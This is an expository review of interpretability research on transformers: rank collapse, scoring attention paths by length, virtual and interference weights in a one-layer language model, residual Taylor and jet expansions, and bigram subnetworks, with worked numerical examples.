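In experiments on variants of BERT with random weights, adding layer normalisation alone kept the differences between positions well above zero. Trained versions of BERT, GPT-2, T5 and ALBERT all kept full rank through their layers, although their vectors increasingly pointed in similar directions.

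Cirrincione (2026), in *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking*, takes a different view of normalisation, proving that under mild conditions it preserves affine rank exactly and so neither causes nor cures collapse. The two results are compatible, because rank is a poor measure of how much positions differ. The rows $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 0.000001)$ are almost identical but form a matrix of rank two. Cirrincione also argues that skip connections generically prevent collapse without MLPs. His theorem covers "almost every" input of deficient rank, but such inputs already have measure zero in the space he uses, so the guarantee is weak. It also can't cover full collapse, because if all positions hold the same vector, attention returns the same output at each, and adding the skip connection leaves them identical.

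Skip connections also don't protect every trained network. In *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied 48-layer language models with causal masks, skip connections and MLPs. In the original transformer design, normalisation comes after each layer's output joins the stream, so attention has the same relative weight at every depth and keeps making positions more alike. Some models with this design collapsed during training, and then did little better than predicting each token's overall frequency. Most newer models normalise only each layer's input. Their stream grows with depth, so at the start of training each further layer changes it proportionally less, and positions become alike more slowly. *Force without transmission* (2026) attributes collapse in much smaller networks, with 9 to 11 million parameters, to a weakened skip connection. Larger initial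 weights and rising weight decay caused no collapse when the connection was intact.

The theoretical limit can also be far from what happens at realistic depths. *Clustering in causal attention masking* proves that tokens under a causal mask eventually form a single cluster, but notes that simulations rarely show this.

All these results concern the whole output. A network's long paths can contribute little even when its positions stay distinct, so the importance of those paths has to be measured directly.

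### Scoring paths by length

Dong and colleagues used three tasks, each of which requires an answer for every token.

- In memorisation, the network learns random binary labels for 500 English sentences of 128 tokens each. The labels follow no rule, so this tests capacity alone.
- In sorting, it receives eight letters drawn from an alphabet of ten and gives each letter's position in alphabetical order. There were 1,000 training sequences and 200 test sequences.
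- In the convex hull task, it receives ten points in the plane and decides which of them lie on the *convex hull*, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. There were 10,000 training sequences.

All three networks had six layers. The first two had two heads per layer and the third had three. Their hidden dimensions were 250, 48 and 84, respectively. The number of paths of each length is as follows.

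| Path length | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads per layer | 1 | 12 | 60 | 160 | 240 | 192 | 64 | 729 |
| Three heads per layer | 1 | 18 | 135 | 540 | 1,215 | 1,458 | 729 | 4,096 |

They trained each network normally, with all its paths active. They then drew a random set of paths of the same length, added up their outputs, normalised the sum and used it alone to make predictions. They repeated this five times for each of several set sizes.

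Sets of length-one paths reached accuracies above 0.8 on memorisation, 0.6 on sorting and 0.65 on the convex hull. Longer paths were not much better than a random guess. The difference was smallest for the convex hull, where the longer paths' accuracy also varied more from one set to another. Accuracy fell with path length across model sizes.

It is unclear whether these networks contained MLPs. The formula for an isolated path is a product of attention patterns and value matrices, with no MLP, but Dong and colleagues also call the trained network "the transformer" and say they trained it without modifications. If the networks had no MLPs, the paths add up to the network's output, apart from biases and normalisation. If they did have MLPs, the paths leave out part of the computation, and their scores could be low because the later weights were trained on vectors that MLPs had changed.

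### What a path's own score leaves out

Dong and colleagues infer from these scores that the transformer relies almost exclusively on short paths. Their test differs in several ways from truncation, which would remove all the long paths and only those.

The experiment samples paths, so it can easily miss a weak signal spread over many of them. Suppose each of the 240 length-four paths moves the output towards the correct one of two labels by 0.05 on average, with independent noise of standard deviation 1. One path alone would be right 52% of the time, ten together 56%, and all 240 together 78%. Real paths share heads, so their noise isn't independent and the gain from combining them would probably be smaller. Even so, a near-chance score for a few paths doesn't establish that all paths of that length together would score near chance.

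Normalising the sum also removes information about its size. Long paths that contribute a lot in the intact network can get the same score as long paths that contribute very little, if their outputs point in the same direction.

More importantly, long paths may correct errors in the short ones. Suppose the correct label is $+1$ or $-1$, and the short paths output the label plus an error that is zero 60% of the time and otherwise $+2$ or $-2$ at random. The short paths give the right sign whenever the error is zero and half the time when it isn't, so their accuracy is 80%. Suppose also that the long paths output the negative of the error, which is unrelated to the label. The long paths are right only 50% of the time on their own, but the two groups together are always right, so dropping the long paths would lower accuracy by 20 percentage points. Conversely, long paths that score well alone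 may add little because they only repeat what the short ones already provide.

The result for length zero is another reason for caution. Dong and colleagues report that this path has no useful information about the task, probably because it doesn't use information from other tokens. That makes sense for the convex hull task, where they shifted each set of points by a random amount, so one point's coordinates reveal little. But in sorting, a single letter is informative, because "a" usually belongs near the front. Choosing the most likely position for each letter would be right about 40% of the time if ties are broken at random, compared with 12.5% for guessing. If the length-zero path was useless for sorting too, its score shows how this trained network used the path, not what the path could have contributed.

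Elhage and colleagues measured the loss for two layers as they added each order to the lower ones. Doing the same here would take only eight runs per network and would include the effect of any corrections that the long paths make. Dong and colleagues' experiment shows that single-head terms alone can do a good part of these tasks in a six-layer network, so truncating at a low order is worth trying.

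### A theory that weights pairs of paths

*Dissecting the Interplay of Attention Paths in a Statistical Mechanics Theory* (Tiberi, Mignacco and colleagues, 2024) analyses a network in which paths affect one another's usefulness. The network has several attention layers but no MLPs or skip connections, so all its paths have the same length. Every head computes its pattern from the original input, which rules out Q- and K-composition. The theory takes the queries and keys as given and describes what the network learns in its other weights.

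Its predictions for a new input depend on a *kernel*, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. The kernel is

$$K(x, x') = \frac{1}{H^L}\sum_{\pi,\,\pi'} U_{\pi\pi'}\, C_{\pi\pi'}(x, x') .$$

Here $\pi$ and $\pi'$ are paths. $C_{\pi\pi'}$ compares the first input, averaged by the patterns along $\pi$, with the second input, averaged along $\pi'$. $U_{\pi\pi'}$ is the overlap between the weights the network has learned for the two paths. In an infinitely wide network with relatively little training data, $U$ gives every path equal weight and gives pairs of different paths zero weight. When the width is finite and comparable to the number of training examples, the network can learn to suppress some paths and combine others.

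Tiberi and colleagues illustrated this with a synthetic task. A hidden state switches between two values over 30 steps, with a probability of either 0.3 or 0.7 at each step, and the network must decide which probability applies from noisy observations. They used two layers of two heads, which gives four paths. They designed one path to solve the task, and a network with only that path was right about 94% of the time. Each of the other three paths included at least one head with random queries and keys and scored about 50% by itself.

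Two of those three paths made the network worse when added to the good path, while the third made it better, especially when the data were noisier. The network learned negatively correlated weights for this third path and the good one, which suggests that it used the third path to subtract noise. So, as in the arithmetic example above, scores for isolated paths failed to distinguish a helpful path from two harmful ones, this time in a real network.

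All four paths pass through two heads, so the experiment can't determine whether long paths matter more than Dong and colleagues thought. It does show that the kind of evidence they used can't answer that question.

Tiberi and colleagues also used $U$ to decide what to remove from a network trained by gradient descent to match images after seeing one example of each class. The network had two layers of four heads, and they scored each head by summing the sizes of the entries of $U$ for all paths through it. Removing the two lowest-scoring heads cut the number of parameters by 25% and barely reduced accuracy on new classes from the training dataset. Accuracy improved on a second dataset, of clothing images. The two heads were in seven or eight of the network's 16 paths, depending on whether they were in the same layer, so a large share of the paths was dispensable. Sorting the paths by order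 could not have identified which ones, because they all had the same length.

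## A one-layer language model with an MLP

An MLP breaks the path expansion even in a one-layer model. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) points out that Elhage and colleagues could analyse a one-layer attention-only model without referring to its hidden states, but that an ordinary MLP makes this impossible. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) rewrites a one-layer model with an MLP as 331 million direct connections and measures how individual connections affect its predictions.

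With only one attention layer, the model has no virtual attention heads to drop. Its longest paths pass through an attention head and then the MLP, so path length here also counts the MLP as a step.

### Six families of connections

The model has four attention heads, followed by an MLP with 1,024 neurons. Its residual stream has 256 dimensions and its vocabulary has 4,096 tokens. It has 2.9 million parameters, about 2.1 million of them in the embedding and unembedding. It has no layer normalisation, so the expansion needs no scale factors. Its loss on unseen text is 3.38 nats, compared with 8.32 for a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. The loss was still falling when training stopped, so this is a weak model even for its size.

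Single neurons in an MLP often respond to several unrelated things, which makes their connections hard to interpret. Turner and colleagues therefore trained a *transcoder* with 4,096 units, called features. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) describes a transcoder as a wider MLP that imitates the original while keeping few of its units active. Each feature adds up its inputs and a constant, then outputs the total if it exceeds a threshold and zero otherwise.

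The imitation is imperfect, so they add what it misses back to the logits at every token. The rewritten model then gives exactly the same output as the original, but the connections they score leave out some of what the MLP does. The omitted part may not be negligible. In another one-layer model, Bricken and colleagues extracted features with a sparse autoencoder and recovered 79% of the loss reduction that the MLP provided.

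The next step is to multiply the matrices between each pair of endpoints. Each entry of the result is a *virtual weight*. For example, one entry of $W_U W_E$ is the amount that the token "IN" adds directly to the logit of "E". The virtual weights fall into six families. Their inputs include the model's 1,024 positions as well as its 4,096 tokens, because the model adds a position vector to the residual stream.

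| Family | Weights (millions) | Share | Path lengths that use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token to logit | 21.0 | 6% | 0 |
| Token through a head to logit | 83.9 | 25% | 1 |
| Token to feature | 21.0 | 6% | 1 |
| Feature to logit | 16.8 | 5% | 1 and 2 |
| Token through a head to feature | 83.9 | 25% | 2 |
| Query-key | 104.9 | 32% | None (sets the attention patterns) |

A route from a token to a feature to a logit has length one, and a route that also passes through a head before the feature has length two. About 344 billion routes have length two, because each of the 83.9 million weights that lead through a head to a feature can continue to any of 4,096 logits. A feature's threshold applies to the total of its inputs, both directly from the current token and through heads, so the routes are not separate terms of a sum.

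### Connections that nobody would design

The model has 331 million virtual weights but only 2.9 million parameters, so training can't set the virtual weights independently. Each token-to-logit weight is the dot product of two vectors in a 256-dimensional space, and thousands of vectors share that space, so changing one vector to adjust one weight also changes others. Unwanted weights can appear with as few as three unit vectors in a plane. If the vectors are 120 degrees apart, each has a dot product of 1 with itself and −0.5 with the other two. A model with these weights would have the −0.5 weights even if only the three weights of 1 were useful.

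*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) studied this in networks trained to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then recover them. Ideally each feature would connect only to itself, but the trained networks had many other connections too. In a second network trained from a different random start, the intended connections were again clearly positive, while the others were unrelated to those in the first network. In a more elaborate version, the unwanted connections overlapped in size with the intended ones, so discarding small weights would not have separated them.

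Turner and colleagues call the unwanted connections *interference weights*. In the language model, the term covers any virtual weight that is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

### Completing "ACETYLCHOLINE"

Turner and colleagues' main example is ACETYLCHOLINE, the name of a neurotransmitter, which appears in capitalised paper titles in the training text. After the token "IN", the model should predict "E". They split the logits into contributions from the direct path, the attention heads and the MLP. The direct path scores " Mrs" highest, the heads "ely" and the MLP "ATION". All three also give "E" a fairly high score, and it has the highest total.

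For example, this happens if each path adds 3 to the logit of its own top token, 2 to "E" and nothing to the other two paths' top tokens. "E" then totals 6 and each path's top token totals 3. With these numbers, any two of the paths would also be enough, since "E" would total 4. So the example shows that no single path gives the answer, but not that the model needs all three. The MLP's contribution also mixes routes of length one and two, so the three paths are not cleanly separated by length.

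The largest token-to-logit weight from "IN" leads to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. It is an interference weight and can only make predictions worse. Reading it at face value would wrongly suggest that the model has learned a rule about "utions".

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues measure two properties of a weight. Its *effectiveness* is how much it changes the model's output probabilities, for better or worse. If $a$ is the vector of amounts that the weight adds to each logit, and $p$ contains the output probabilities, then

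$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\big],$$

where the variance weights each entry of $a$ by that token's probability and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over text. This estimates, in nats, how far the probabilities would move if the weight were absent. Adding the same amount to every logit has zero variance, as it should, because the softmax ignores such a change.

For a weight $w$ that leads to a single logit $j$, the formula becomes $\tfrac{1}{2} w^2\, \mathbb{E}[s^2 p_j(1-p_j)]$, where $s$ is the activity of the source. Suppose a source token occurs once in every 1,000 positions and adds 2 to the logit of a target token. The weight's effectiveness is 0.0005 nats if the target has a probability of 0.5 at those positions, but only 0.000000002 nats if the probability is one in a million. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is ineffective because other paths lower the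 logit of "utions" so much that a large addition to it has little effect on the prediction. The weight's effectiveness is about 1,000 times lower than that of the most effective weights from "IN".

*Helpfulness* is the average rise in loss when one deletes the weight. A negative value means that the weight is harmful. At a single position, deleting a contribution of $sw$ to logit $j$ changes the loss by

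$$\ln\!\big(1 - p_j(1 - e^{-sw})\big) + \begin{cases} sw & \text{if } j \text{ is the correct token} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

When the weight contributes 2 to the logit of $j$ and $j$ has probability 0.5, deleting the weight raises the loss by 1.43 nats if $j$ is correct and lowers it by 0.57 nats if it isn't. The weight therefore helps on average if $j$ is correct more than 28% of the time at such positions. "utions" is never correct after "IN", so deleting that weight always lowers the loss, though only slightly.

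Helpfulness is close to what a researcher wants to know, but estimating it takes a lot of data, because most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others. It also takes a lot of compute for weights that don't lead directly to logits. Turner and colleagues calculated effectiveness for every weight, over about 537 million tokens, and helpfulness for samples.

Ranking the weights from "IN" by effectiveness moves "utions" far down and puts "E" second, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often. The ranking is less reliable for a feature that responds to the ends of French words. That feature's largest raw weights lead to Arabic script, and sorting by effectiveness moves these down, but some harmful weights remain among the helpful ones. Raw size alone works well for a feature that responds to Chinese text, whose largest weights are helpful and lead to fragments of Chinese characters.

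In a sample of 1,111 weights from all six families, the most effective were helpful. In each family, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Helpful and harmful weights were mixed at moderate levels of effectiveness.

### Deleting weights one by one

Turner and colleagues then deleted virtual weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on held-out text.

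| Share of weights deleted | Weights left (millions) | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 | 0.00015 |
| 70% | 99 | 0.011 |
| 85% | 50 | 0.070 |

They round the last figure up to 0.1. The whole model's loss is 4.94 nats lower than a uniform guess's, so deleting 70% of the weights removes about 0.2% of that improvement, and deleting 85% removes 1.4%. Deleting the smallest weights first, regardless of their effects, gave much worse results.

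The deleted weights could have had a large joint effect even though each had a tiny one. The least effective 70% comprises 232 million weights, each with an effectiveness of at most $1.3 \times 10^{-10}$ nats, so their individual values sum to at most 0.03 nats. But effectiveness grows with the square of the change in the logits, so two identical changes together have four times the effectiveness of one. If the deleted weights had mostly pushed the predictions in the same direction, their joint effect could have been far greater than 0.03 nats. The measured rise of 0.011 nats suggests that they mostly didn't reinforce one another.

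Even with 85% of their virtual weights removed, the pruned models still have about 17 times as many virtual weights as the original model has parameters. When Turner and colleagues kept only 1%, roughly the original parameter count, performance suffered badly.

A better criterion than effectiveness probably wouldn't make much difference. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, many of them only very slightly. Turner and colleagues estimate that the most helpful 2.43% of all weights provide 90% of the total helpfulness, and the most helpful 13.6% provide 99%. These estimates add up the effects of deleting weights separately, so deleting the rest together could have a quite different effect. Turner and colleagues suspect that tokens and transcoder features are the wrong units for a really sparse description, which might need units such as languages or parts of speech.

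### Deleting a whole path length

The study supports the claim that most individual connections can be removed, but it doesn't support dropping all the routes of a given length. Pruning keeps the most effective weights wherever they are, while truncation would discard a route because of its length, even if it were one of the most useful in the model. Every family contains clearly helpful weights. Truncation leaves the attention patterns unchanged, so it wouldn't apply to the largest family, query-key.

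In the study, the weights that lead to features, like the query-key weights, are generally less effective and less helpful than those that lead to logits. This doesn't justify keeping only short routes, because deleting all of a feature's inputs would leave it with only its constant, even if each input matters little alone. The feature-to-logit weights, many of which are highly effective, would then be useless.

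Turner and colleagues traced in detail one feature that depends on both kinds of input. It responds to line breaks in blocks of code that declare variables or functions. Most of the input that activates it comes from the heads, which attend to earlier tokens such as "public". The heads provide about as much input at spaces and tabs as at line breaks. The feature distinguishes them through the token-to-feature weights, which are strongly negative for other whitespace tokens but not for the line break.

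A made-up example shows why the routes can't simply be added. Suppose the feature's threshold is 10, and the heads contribute 12 in code and 3 in ordinary prose. A line break adds 1 and a tab subtracts 6. In code, the feature's total is 13 at a line break, so it is active, and 6 at a tab, so it is inactive. In prose, it is inactive at both. Without the heads' input, it would never be active. Without the token's direct input, it would also be active at tabs in code.

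Position reaches this feature both directly and through the heads, and the two inputs nearly cancel, leaving a roughly constant amount. The largest positive direct weights into the feature come from positions, so the direct weights alone would suggest that it responds to where a token is in the text. Removing only the path through the heads would leave the direct position input uncorrected.

One could make the routes additive by treating the features as truncation treats attention patterns. Record which features are active in the intact model and keep that choice fixed. Let $x$ be the embedded text, $h$ the combined output of the heads, $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ the transcoder's input and output matrices, and $M$ a matrix that keeps the active features and sets the others to zero. Apart from a term for the features' constants and the correction for the transcoder's errors, the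 logits are then

$$W_U x + W_U h + W_U W_{\text{out}} M W_{\text{in}}\, x + W_U W_{\text{out}} M W_{\text{in}}\, h .$$

The terms have lengths zero, one, one and two, and one could add them in sequence and record the loss each time. (Researchers who study larger models sometimes expand the non-linear blocks as Taylor series instead.)

Fixing the active features hides some of the computation, just as freezing attention patterns does. At a tab in code, the tab's negative weight keeps the example feature inactive, but $M$ removes the feature at that position, which hides the weight's effect. Turner and colleagues therefore let the active features change when they scored the effectiveness of weights that lead to features. They recalculated each feature without the weight in question, which shows when the weight had kept the feature inactive. For query-key weights they kept the active features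 fixed, so those scores leave out cases where a change in attention would switch a feature on or off.

Removing a whole MLP gives some idea of how much dropping many routes at once can raise the loss. A reader's comment on *sparse mlp distillation*, a LessWrong post, gives figures for a four-layer model trained on simple stories, also without layer normalisation. Its loss was 1.13 nats, and setting the output of one MLP to zero raised it to between 1.56 and 3.72, depending on the layer. The smallest increase, 0.43 nats, is about six times the increase from deleting 85% of the virtual weights in the one-layer model. The comparison is rough, because the models and texts differ and removing an MLP from a deeper model also disturbs the layers after it.

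## Pretrained language models expanded into paths

In the one-layer model, recording which features are active restores an exact sum over paths. Models such as GPT-2 and Llama 2 are harder to expand. They have an MLP in every layer, their activation functions are smooth, so a neuron has no clear on or off state to record, and they normalise the residual stream before each block reads it. (A *block* is any component that reads the stream and adds its output back, usually an attention layer or an MLP.)

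Researchers have proposed two general methods for expanding such networks into paths that can be studied separately. Neither method guarantees that the paths add up to the model's output, so it is harder to tell what is lost by dropping the long ones.

### Why the parts no longer add up

The ReLU activation function leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose one path contributes 2 to a ReLU neuron's input and another contributes −1. The neuron receives 1 and outputs 1. If it received each contribution separately, it would output 2 and 0, which add up to 2. The difference of −1 can't be assigned to either path alone, because the negative contribution has no effect by itself but halves the output when the positive one is present.

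Normalisation causes the same problem. Suppose a block divides each vector by its length, which is close to what layer normalisation does. The vectors (3, 0) and (0, 4) add up to (3, 4), which has length 5 and normalises to (0.6, 0.8). Normalised separately, they become (1, 0) and (0, 1), which add up to (1, 1). Dividing both original vectors by 5, the length recorded for their sum, makes the parts add up again, as in attention-only models. But each part's share then depends on both vectors, because the length of the sum does.

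If every block were linear, a network with $L$ blocks would be an exact sum of $2^L$ paths, because each path either passes through or skips each block. GPT-2 small has 12 attention layers and 12 MLPs, which gives about 16.8 million paths even without separating the heads. When the blocks are non-linear, one can still list these paths and compute what each would produce alone, but those outputs don't sum to the model's output.

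Changing the architecture avoids part of the problem. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) studies *bilinear* MLPs, which multiply two linear functions of the input and have no other activation function. In the simplest case, a neuron squares the sum of its inputs, so inputs of 2 and −1 give $(2-1)^2 = 4 + 1 - 4 = 1$. The expansion is exact, but its last term, −4, comes from the two inputs together. Existing models with other activation functions need an approximation.

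### Expanding in powers of a scale

Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, multiply each block's output by a number $\lambda$, so that block $i$ turns $z$ into $z + \lambda F_i(z)$. Their Residual Expansion Theorem gives the output of $n$ blocks as

$$R(z) = z + \lambda \sum_{i} F_i(z) + \lambda^2 \sum_{i<j} F_j'(z)\,F_i(z) + O(\lambda^3),$$

where $F_j'(z)$ is the matrix of derivatives of block $j$ at $z$, and $O(\lambda^3)$ stands for everything with a third or higher power of $\lambda$.

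Two blocks are enough to see where this comes from. The first adds $\lambda F_1(z)$ to the stream, and the second then adds $\lambda F_2(z + \lambda F_1(z))$. A Taylor series, which approximates a function near a point from its derivatives there, turns the second addition into

$$\lambda F_2(z) + \lambda^2 F_2'(z)F_1(z) + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda^3 F_2''(z)\big[F_1(z), F_1(z)\big] + \dots$$

If the blocks are attention layers with frozen patterns, then $F_2'(z)F_1(z)$ is $H_2H_1z$, the virtual heads of the original path expansion. All higher derivatives are zero, so the series stops there. If the second block is an MLP, the $\lambda^3$ term is generally not zero, although the information still passes through only two blocks. The power of $\lambda$ therefore matches the number of blocks on a path only when the blocks are linear.

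How good the approximation is depends on the size of $\lambda$. Take $F_1(z) = z$, $F_2(z) = z^2$ and a starting value of 1.

| $\lambda$ | Full output | Zeroth power | First power | Second power | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.221 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

An ordinary transformer corresponds to $\lambda = 1$. Writing its blocks as a small $\lambda$ times larger blocks doesn't change the size of the terms, so the theorem doesn't imply that the terms beyond the second power are small in a trained model.

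Two assumptions also limit how directly the formula applies to language models. The output layer must be linear apart from a constant, which excludes the final normalisation in GPT-2 and Llama 2. The blocks must be smooth for the Taylor series to apply. For example, a ReLU has slope 1 at an input of 2, so adding −3 to the input gives −1 under the Taylor series, but the true output is 0. For ReLU networks, the expansion works only while the earlier blocks' outputs are too small to switch neurons on or off.

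Dherin and Munn mainly use the theorem to explain why very deep networks are hard to train without normalisation. There are at least $\binom{n}{k}$ terms with $\lambda^k$, so at $\lambda = 1$ the output can become extremely large as depth increases. Setting $\lambda = 1/n$ prevents this. With 100 blocks, if all terms have size 1 before scaling and point the same way, the terms with $\lambda$, $\lambda^2$ and $\lambda^3$ contribute totals of 1, 0.50 and 0.16.

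They tested this on convolutional networks that classify small images. At 100 layers, networks with neither normalisation nor scaling failed to train. Those with $\lambda = 1/n$ reached 87.5% accuracy, and those with $\lambda = 1/\sqrt{n}$ reached 89.0%, the same as with normalisation. At 1,000 layers, accuracy was 81.5% with $1/n$ and 86.8% with $1/\sqrt{n}$. Dherin and Munn suggest that $1/n$ may suppress the higher powers too much.

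That would mean the higher powers are useful, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. Changing $\lambda$ also changes the first-power terms, and each network learns new blocks to suit its scale. The size of the higher powers at $\lambda = 1/\sqrt{n}$ is also unclear. With 100 blocks, the first three powers contribute 10, 50 and 162 if their terms point the same way, but typically 1, 0.70 and 0.40 if the terms point in unrelated directions. Dropping the higher powers from a trained network would be a more direct test. Dherin and Munn leave transformers to future work.

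### Jets and their remainder

The other method doesn't need small blocks. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation*, expand each block around several points at once. They developed the method further with other co-authors in *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets* (2026). A *jet* of degree $k$ is a Taylor series cut off after the $k$-th derivative. If a block $f$ receives a sum of contributions $x_1 + \dots + x_N$, the method takes a jet centred on each contribution, evaluates it at the whole sum, and forms a weighted average:

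$$f\Big(\sum_i x_i\Big) = \sum_i w_i\, J^k f(x_i) + \delta .$$

The weights $w_i$ are nonnegative and sum to 1. The *remainder* $\delta$ is what is left after subtracting the average.

For a ReLU with inputs 2 and −1, the correct output is 1. The two jets give the following values.

| Centre | Degree 0 | Degree 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 + 1 × (1 − 2) = 1 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 + 0 × (1 + 1) = 0 |

At degree one, putting all the weight on the first centre gives the right answer, 1, while equal weights give 0.5 and leave a remainder of 0.5. At degree zero, equal weights happen to give 1, but with inputs of 3 and −1 they would give 1.5 instead of 2. Someone free to choose the weights could match any value between 0 and 2 at degree zero, so a small remainder doesn't necessarily mean the expansion has captured how the neuron works.

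Raising the degree doesn't always help either. The jet centred on −1 stays at 0 however many derivatives it includes, because every derivative is zero at that point. Chen and colleagues warn that remainders generally don't vanish as the degree rises, since the centres can be far from the sum.

They also prove that networks whose only non-linearities are ReLUs have exact degree-one expansions if the weights can depend on the input. In a layer with many neurons, each neuron may need its own weights. Suppose two paths contribute 2 and −1 to one neuron, and 1 and −3 to another. The first neuron needs all its weight on the first path. The second neuron's correct output is 0, so it needs all its weight on the second path. Choosing weights this way amounts to recording which neurons are active, as one can do with the transcoder features of the one-layer model.

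Applying the method at every block and then at the output gives $2^L$ paths again. With two blocks, one path skips both, two pass through only one block, and one passes through both. *Path length* is the number of blocks on a path, and *degree* is the number of derivatives used to approximate each block. The two are independent, so a degree-zero expansion can include a path through all the blocks. Chen and colleagues call the degree the "order" of the jet, but this order is unrelated to the number of attention heads on a path.

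The degree also affects what a path's output means. At degree zero, a jet depends only on its centre. At degree one, the jet centred on 2 gives the right answer by using the slope at 2 to account for the −1. Its output therefore depends on both contributions, although it is labelled with only one of them.

### What high similarity to the model's logits means

Chen and colleagues used *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two lists of logits are proportional, to compare some of their expansions with the actual logits of GPT-2, GPT-2 large and GPT-Neo 2.7B, an open model with 32 layers. The average similarity over 100 sentences was often between 0.85 and 1.

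These scores provide little evidence about whether short paths dominate, because Chen and colleagues' *joint lens* doesn't drop any long paths through the layers. It expands only the last step, where the model normalises the stream and converts it to logits. The centres of the expansion are the outputs of the individual layers, taken from a run of the intact model, so the output of layer 20 already includes the effects of everything that layer read from the first 19.

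Their *iterative lens* instead has a single centre, the residual stream after some chosen layer. At degree zero, this is the *logit lens*, a common technique that applies the final normalisation and the unembedding to an intermediate stream as if the model had ended there. At degree one, the expansion adds the slope at that point times the difference between the final stream and the intermediate one. If the normalisation and unembedding were linear, the degree-one expansion would give the model's exact logits from any layer, however much the later layers had changed the stream.

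In one of Chen and colleagues' GPT-Neo examples, the input is the eight-token text "new simple neural architecture, the Transformer". After the first layer, the degree-zero lens predicts "Supporters" at every position, while the degree-one lens matches the full model's top prediction at five of the eight. They suggest that higher degrees may trace the indirect effects of early layers. A simpler explanation, based on the formula, is that the degree-one lens already includes the final stream.

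Cosine similarity is also a poor guide to predictions. For the same sentence, the paper gives the top token predicted by each model and by its joint lens, whose weights are fitted to that sentence.

| Model | Degree | Cosine similarity | Top tokens that match |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0 | 1.000 | 5 of 8 |
| GPT-2 | 1 | 1.000 | 1 of 8 |
| GPT-2 large | 0 | 0.980 | 4 of 8 |
| GPT-2 large | 1 | 0.994 | 6 of 8 |
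| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 0 | 0.977 | 2 of 8 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 1 | 0.993 | 8 of 8 |

One sentence isn't enough to rank the models, but the GPT-2 rows show that cosine similarity can round to 1 even when most predictions differ. This can happen when all the logits share a large offset, which affects cosine similarity but not the softmax output. For example, the logits (−100, −98) and (−98, −100) have a cosine similarity of 0.9998, but the most likely token is different in each.

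None of this contradicts what Chen and colleagues claim for the method. They write that their expansions "do not (seek to) approximate the input function in any strict sense". The paths and the remainder always add up to the model's output, because the remainder is defined as whatever the paths miss. Chen and colleagues aim to isolate pieces of the computation that a person can read, and a piece can be worth reading even if it explains only a small part of the output. They don't measure how much the loss rises when the remainder and the long paths are removed, which one would need to know to judge truncation.

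### Reading bigrams without running any text

Only the *jet bigrams* consist of short paths. They leave out attention, so each path depends only on the current token. Chen and colleagues use the direct path and the paths through exactly one MLP, at degree zero. For an MLP path, they feed the token's embedding into that MLP, skipping all other blocks, and convert the output to logits. Doing this for every token in the vocabulary gives a table of scores for all pairs of tokens, without running the model on any text.

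The tables contain plausible token pairs. In OLMo-7B, an open model with published training checkpoints, the top pairs are meaningless at the start of training, but by the end they include "its own", "make sure" and "more than". Versions of Llama 2 trained further on code have new pairs typical of code, such as the two parts of "**kwargs", a common expression in Python. One can't infer from these pairs how much the paths matter to predictions, and Chen and colleagues expect the remainder to be large for these models, since a language model does much more than predict from the last token.

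They checked some of the paths by removing the corresponding component and measuring the change in a relevant logit. The changes were mostly large for MLPs. Removing an MLP in Llama 2 that seemed to promote the ending "-ing" lowered the logit by 14.61, but removing a similar one in OLMo-7B lowered it by only 0.58.

They extended the method to attention heads with *jet trigrams*, whose paths run from the embedding through one head to the output, and tested four heads in the first layer of OLMo-7B.

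| Apparent role of the head | Example | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical text | "Lemma let" → "s" | −0.1570 |
| Dates | "20", "23" → "-" | −0.0093 |
| "for … purposes" | "for use" → "purposes" | −0.0019 |
| "into account …" | "into account" → "possible" | −0.0001 |

All four changes have the expected sign but are small. The largest lowers the odds of the token by about 15%, and the smallest by 0.01%. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because other components may do the same job, so the model depends little on the head, and because the paths exclude any route that continues from the head through an MLP.

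Removing a component also removes every path through it, so neither set of removals tests a short path by itself. The drop of 14.61 shows that the MLP matters for "-ing", but the path from the embedding through that MLP to the output could account for any share of the drop.

Another comparison suggests that these short paths can miss important changes in behaviour. Llama 2's developers trained a chat version of the model further with human feedback. On ToxiGen, a benchmark of toxic language, the original scores 21.25 and the chat version scores 0. But the total probability that the jet bigrams give to a list of toxic pairs falls only from 0.03445 to 0.03377. Chen and colleagues conclude that the training hid the toxic associations without erasing them. As further evidence, they report that with strongly suggestive context the chat model produced toxic text 84% of the time, compared with 88%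 for the original. Whatever made the chat model behave better on ordinary prompts therefore lies mostly outside the pairs and paths they measured.

### Where the bigrams are

In an attention-only model, only the direct path is limited to bigram statistics. An MLP can add other such paths, since it can also make a prediction from the current token alone. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) looked for the parts of trained models that are sufficient for bigram predictions.

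They used GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to about a billion parameters. Pythia is a family of open models released for research. For each model, they kept the parameters fixed and trained a *mask*, which multiplies each parameter by a number between 0 and 1. Training pushed the masked model's output towards the true bigram probabilities, while a penalty pushed the mask's values towards zero. They gradually sharpened the mask during training until nearly every value was close to 0 or 1. The parameters with a mask value of 1 form the *bigram subnetwork*, which always includes the embedding, unembedding and normalisation parameters.

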